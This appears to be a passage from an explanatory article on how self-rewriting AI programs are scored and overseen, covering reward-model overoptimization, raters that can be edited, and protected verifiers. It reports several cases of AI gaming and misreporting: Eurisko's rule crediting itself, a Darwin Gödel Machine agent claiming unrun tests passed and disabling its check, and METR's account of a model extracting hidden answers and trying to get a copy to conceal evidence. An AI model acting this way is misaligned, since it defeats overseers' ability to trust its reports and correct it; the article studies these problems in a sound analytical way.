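√(min(log *M*, *K*)).

The amount of comparison data or the amount of search, whichever is smaller, sets the limit, so increasing only the other gains nothing. This upper limit holds however people turn the comparisons into a rater, because an output that the data give no information about is on average no better than any other.

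They tested the formula by using a 70-billion-parameter rater in place of people and training much smaller raters on 600 to 300,000 of its choices. The best true score that each small rater could achieve closely tracked √(log *M*). This growth is slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log *M*) by only 1.4. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the choices. For the smallest rater, however, plain log *M* fitted almost exactly as well, so the square root is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers found each peak by looking at the true score. Someone who relies on a rater in practice cannot see that score, so they don't know when to stop.

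For best-of-*n* choice, *K* is about log *n* − 1, so the formula suggests that the number of candidates worth ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons used to train the rater. Applying this to self-rewriting is an extrapolation, because the study ranked answers to prompts rather than code edits and used comparisons that existed before the search began. A program that keeps changing could collect new comparisons along the way, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

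Combining several raters, or marking down outputs on which a rater is uncertain, reduces overoptimization in the studies reviewed but does not eliminate it. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that, apart from trivial cases, raising one score can lower another unless both rank all possible behaviours in the same order, a standard few raters will ever meet.

### Choosing between the two signals

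Playing more games averages out the noise in the results, so a tester who is unsure whether an edit helped can play another thousand and get a win rate close to the true value. Running a rater model repeatedly on the same output doesn't remove its bias, which can only be corrected with new information from people or the world.

People must first make the comparisons used to train a rater model, but once trained, it is fast and needs little compute. It gives a score in one run, while a game result may take hundreds of matches, and it can score unfinished work.

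The larger difference is that a rater model can be used for more aims than a game result can. A game result exists only where somebody has defined winning. It suits chess and Core War, and could suit a contest between programs that attack and defend a network, but it doesn't suit an aim such as "make the code easier for a new colleague to understand". A rater model can steer toward almost any outcome on which people can state a preference. That includes outcomes they would regret, because people judge what they see and may miss a slow or hidden harm.

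Game results and rater scores also fail differently. Few people would dispute who won a game, but a win may not show that the program is good. The evolved warriors that beat their assigned opponent lost to most others, and in CodeClash a program wins a round if its opponent submits code that doesn't run. A rater's score can rise while the output gets worse in ways people would notice at once. It may also rise because the program has got better at misleading its judges, which Harris's model predicts when deception adds to the score.

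Many systems use both game results and a rater model. AlphaZero's *v* is in effect a rater, which the search uses thousands of times for every finished game. It stays useful because real results keep correcting it. Kumar and colleagues moved toward this combination when they trained a simple model to predict from a warrior's code how many human warriors it would beat or tie with. The predictions explained 46% of the variation on code not used in training. That is too rough to choose a winner, but the model could screen out weak candidates before the compute-heavy battles.

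### When the rater is part of what gets rewritten

A Core War program can overwrite anything in the shared memory, but the simulator that counts the survivors runs outside that memory. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the solar-panel loop also keep the score where the program cannot edit it. If a rater model is part of the editable program, or shares weights with it, an edit can raise the score by changing the rater.

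Suppose each version is scored by its own rater, and an edit leaves the work unchanged but makes the rater add 5 to every score. The old version scored 0.7 and the new one scores 5.7, so the rule keeps the edit. A random change to the rater could cause this even if no part of the program aims for a higher score, and selection would favour that change over any real improvement to the work worth less than 5 points. Everitt's hedonistic agent made the same mistake with its utility function.

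Scoring both versions of the AI with the old rater prevents an edit from raising the score just by changing the rater. Such an edit leaves the work unchanged, so the scores are equal, and a rule that requires an improvement rejects it. But the rule also rejects every edit that only improves the rater, because a better rater does not immediately produce better work. To let raters improve, the system needs a separate test for them.

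If that test is agreement with the previous rater, errors accumulate. Suppose the first rater agrees with people on 98% of comparisons, each replacement agrees with its predecessor on 98%, and the errors are independent. After *k* raters, agreement with people is (1 + 0.96^*k*)/2. The tenth rater agrees with people 83% of the time and the fiftieth about 56%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The test misses this decline because it compares each rater only with the one before. The errors may not be independent, since a program that selects raters for the high scores they give its own work would push the errors in the same direction.

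Training constantly changes *v*, AlphaZero's prediction of the game result, but AlphaZero avoids such drift because it trains *v* to match the actual result, *z*, which the rules of the game determine. If *v* were its own target, the squared error would always be zero, and the network would learn nothing about winning.

For outcomes without a game, the closest equivalent to *z* is a set of human comparisons that the program cannot edit. The system accepts a new rater only if it predicts those comparisons at least as well as the old one. This test becomes less reliable as it is reused. If 100 raters are each right 90% of the time and all take the same test of 1,000 comparisons, the top scorer will, by chance, seem about 2.4 percentage points better than it is. The raters also need to be tested on the program's current work, which may be very different from the work that people judged at the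 start. People therefore have to keep supplying new comparisons as long as the program keeps rewriting its rater.

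## Observed cases of gamed scores and of human direction

Edits that raise a program's score without improving its work have occurred in practice. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a 1980s program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, ran experiments in fields such as set theory, chip design and war games. Each rule had a number called its worth. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat recounts that one of the first rules the program wrote quickly reached a worth of 999, about the highest possible. The researchers couldn't see what was so good about the rule until they watched it run and found that it listed itself as one of the discoverers whenever Eurisko made a promising conjecture.

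This was hard to prevent, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards the researchers added. The researchers eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another rule classified every rule the program had written as terrible and marked them all for deletion, but luckily it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

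Eurisko learned from some of its bad edits. It once loosened a rule's condition by replacing "and" with "or". The new condition was met more often, but the rule wasn't relevant in the extra cases, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the change. It tracked how well they worked, and one of them, which forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's condition, became permanent. But Eurisko's attempts to modify the code that controlled its main loop always produced bugs.

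### A perfect score without the repair

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case four decades later. The language model inside its agents sometimes wrote that all its tests had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues set up a separate search to fix this. They scored each agent on three programming tasks, giving a maximum of 2 points to an agent that never made up a test run and used its tools properly throughout.

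Over 150 iterations, one line of agents made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2.0. It kept better records of what the agent had done and used them to remove invented results from the output. Another line scored a perfect 2.0 after two edits, but its agent still had the original fault. The second edit had disabled something the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave it alone.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when the agents could see it. Hiding the code did not prevent gaming in this case because the check relied on records that the agent produced. Everitt's chess-playing agent could similarly tamper with the game reports fed to its utility function without changing the function.

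It is unclear whether the model was trying to defeat the check. Comments in the edited code present the change as a new format for the agent's records, which could be an honest description of a careless edit. Either way, the search would favour this agent over the one that scored 1.67.

The people who built the systems reported both cases, and neither paper gives a rate of gaming. The cases show that gaming happens in programs that edit themselves, but not how common it is, because researchers can only report the cases they notice.

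### One test, three results

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, showed how much gaming can distort a measurement when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model did not rewrite itself during the test, but a self-rewriting program could easily use a measurement like this as its score.

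METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent code. METR's estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
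|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it is not a neutral compromise.

Leaving cheated tasks out of the score can also favour the cheating version when a search is choosing between versions. Suppose version A solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, while version B solves 45 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails 25. If cheating counts as success, B wins by 75 to 60. If the tester leaves out the tasks B cheated on, B has solved 45 of 70, or 64%, and still wins. A wins only if cheating counts as failure, which requires the tester to catch it. A tester who missed half of the cheating would score the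 two versions equally.

Penalising detected cheating also rewards cheating that escapes detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would notice something worse. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide it. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

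OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, so the evaluation was not fully independent. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Lenat's remedy, a scorer that the program can't edit, is still the standard one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied it in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*. Their agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and whole method of working, including the procedure that edits them, but not the program that runs Lean and awards the score.

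That program ignores anything the agent claims about its own success. It takes the original theorem, attaches the proof the agent returned and checks the two together in its own copy of Lean. It rejects proofs that use Lean's placeholders for missing steps or commands that could swap in a different theorem. The agent's code runs in a separate process on a copy of the files, and the system reverts or rejects any change it detects to protected files. The evidence for success is the proof itself, not the agent's own records as in the hallucination experiment.

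The starting agent attempted each proof once, with no repairs, and solved 12.7% of 244 held-out problems. After 15 generations, the best agent tested solved 45.1%.

The researchers also let the set of practice problems change, within fixed rules. When the best agent solved more than 30% of the 76 problems, the system could retire up to six that every agent in that generation had solved. It replaced them with harder ones if the best agent had mastered that level. To keep scores comparable, it ran the best agent on the new set. If that agent had solved 40% of the old set and 32% of the new one, the system multiplied all scores on the new set by 40/32 = 1.25. By the end of the run, the corrections had compounded to a factor of 3.17. Each correction relied on one agent's results, so if that agent happened to do badly on a new set, the correction would inflate every agent's later scores.

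In a comparison run on a fixed set of problems, the better of two tested agents solved 32.0% of the held-out problems. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the runs to the changing problems, which kept giving the search something to select for. That is plausible, but each kind of run was done only once, and they tested nine agents from the run with changing problems and two from the other, which gave the first more chances to produce a high result. Results within the run with changing problems also varied widely. An agent from generation 2 solved 38.9% of the held-out problems, while one from generation 9 solved 11.9%, fewer than the starting agent.

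### What a protected scorer leaves open

Even if an AI cannot edit the program that scores it, the score may still measure the wrong thing. Lean, for example, can verify that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but not that the statement captures what a mathematician meant or that the theorem was worth proving.

The proof agents show a milder form of the problem, in which nobody cheated but the score left out something the researchers wanted. Li and colleagues hoped that agents would learn to break a theorem into smaller results, prove those and assemble them. They recorded how well each agent did this but rewarded only complete proofs. The agents often reasoned about such plans and then dropped them. One worked out the exact fix it needed to verify the smaller results separately, then improved its tool for looking up known theorems instead. The most successful method was to write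 a whole proof, read Lean's error messages and try again. A later agent built the full process of planning, proving and assembling, but the pieces often didn't fit together, and it earned no credit for a good attempt.

Eurisko's best-known success shows a wider gap. Lenat used it to design fleets for a 1981 war game tournament. The game had about 200 pages of rules, which Eurisko couldn't change. Eurisko first altered fleets at random, then turned the patterns it found into rules of its own that narrowed its later changes. It won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with small weapons, whereas most human players entered about 20 large ships.

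Many of Eurisko's ideas worked only because of flaws in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. The organisers changed the rules to remove such loopholes, and Eurisko won again the next year with a fast, unarmoured fleet.

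Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to real naval design, but he wanted to win the tournament, and the designs served that purpose. If he had wanted better warships, the same designs would have been score gaming. Someone inspecting the program or the scorer could not tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in what Lenat wanted.

### Who steered Eurisko and Ouroboros

Lenat chose the tournament, and each morning, after Eurisko had run overnight, he deleted rules he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. He attributed about 60% of the win to himself and 40% to Eurisko, although the program produced all the innovative designs.

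A recent experiment gave the program much more control. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hope that had been running for 161 days by 6 August 2026. Hope talked with about 3,600 people by web chat, email, voice and other channels, and edited its own code throughout, with 1,085 recorded changes, or nearly seven a day. The paper calls this "free evolution".

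Hope's ideas for changes came from the people it talked to, from faults in its own records and from its reviews of finished tasks. Users could complain or make suggestions, but Hope decided which to act on. In one directed edit, after people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a check for duplicates. In another, it found without prompting that its reviews of its own code were failing because they included too much text at once, and it rewrote the way it selected files.

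Approval came mainly from a panel of other language models, which checked each proposed change to the code against a written constitution, a list of principles that Hope had to follow and couldn't replace. The system compared the change before and after the review so that Hope couldn't alter it in between. The panel recently blocked 63.5% of proposals. A human operator decided how much of the code Hope could edit, set a spending limit and could shut everything down with a command that bypassed Hope.

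People set limits on the changes but did not choose them individually, and the constitution supplied a broad aim. It instructed the agent to improve its abilities, memory and continuity together, to fix whole classes of error rather than single symptoms, and to justify every part of its code. It also stated that the operator's power to stop or replace the agent took priority.

Hope had no score for comparing one version with the next. The panel could veto a bad change, but a useless one that passed would stay. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that kept every working edit made almost no progress, so it would be useful to know whether Hope became more capable, but Razzhigaev and colleagues don't measure this. Their benchmark results are impressive, including 86.7% on a set of difficult command-line tasks after they removed one success that had exploited a weak check. But these results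 come from frozen copies on a separate line of development, with self-editing turned off.

The paper reports no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown. This is weak evidence because the paper follows only one agent and comes from the people who built that agent. Hope also supplied some of the records and reflections used in the paper. The researchers acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. A fault that both overlook would not appear in the code review or the paper.

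### AI-led research at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build the leading models now use those models to develop the next ones. Each new model then takes over its predecessor's work, so the process resembles a program rewriting itself over a longer cycle. Whether this counts as "recursive self-improvement" depends on the definition. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies use the term for any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others use it only for AI that works toward that goal entirely by itself. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which fits the looser definition.

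In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without people.

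Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February, and collaborated on or led more than 90%. None of the measured work reached AL5, so "led" means that Claude carried out the task while a person still gave the instruction. A higher percentage therefore doesn't by itself mean that Claude has more influence over what the research is for.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028, ABC News reports. It also said that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that the decision whether to pursue it should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic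 choices.

In both accounts, people choose the aims and the AI does more of the execution. In its economic research, Anthropic reports a similar split among users of its coding tool, Claude Code, who made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of those about how to do it. These were customers' programming sessions, so they are only a rough guide to what happens inside a laboratory.

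People find it harder to check an AI's work than to assign it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. In August, the company had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. At this scale, people rely on other programs to select what they review, so they may never see a fault that those programs miss.

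The Decoder, a technology news site, describes three futures that Anthropic set out in June. Progress might stall, it might continue with people controlling its direction, or AI might take over its own development completely. Anthropic places itself on the second path. The published figures can't confirm this self-assessment, because they measure shares of work and blocked actions rather than who decided what to build.

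The figures don't show how much faster research is going, either. If the work Claude leads had once taken 26% of all research time and now took none, research would take 74% as long, so it would go 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to remove half of the total time. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with most of the other work. It could also be smaller, since supervision takes time and people might not have bothered to do some of the tasks by hand.

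Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot reveal this effect and that evidence must come from inside the companies. Outsiders then have to trust the companies' own measurements. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions one such claim, about an Anthropic model's effect on the productivity of the company's staff. It suggests surveying employees who have thought carefully about this effect, then correcting for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy.

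In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams so they can monitor the figures. Anthropic based the August index on its own reading of its internal messages and documents.
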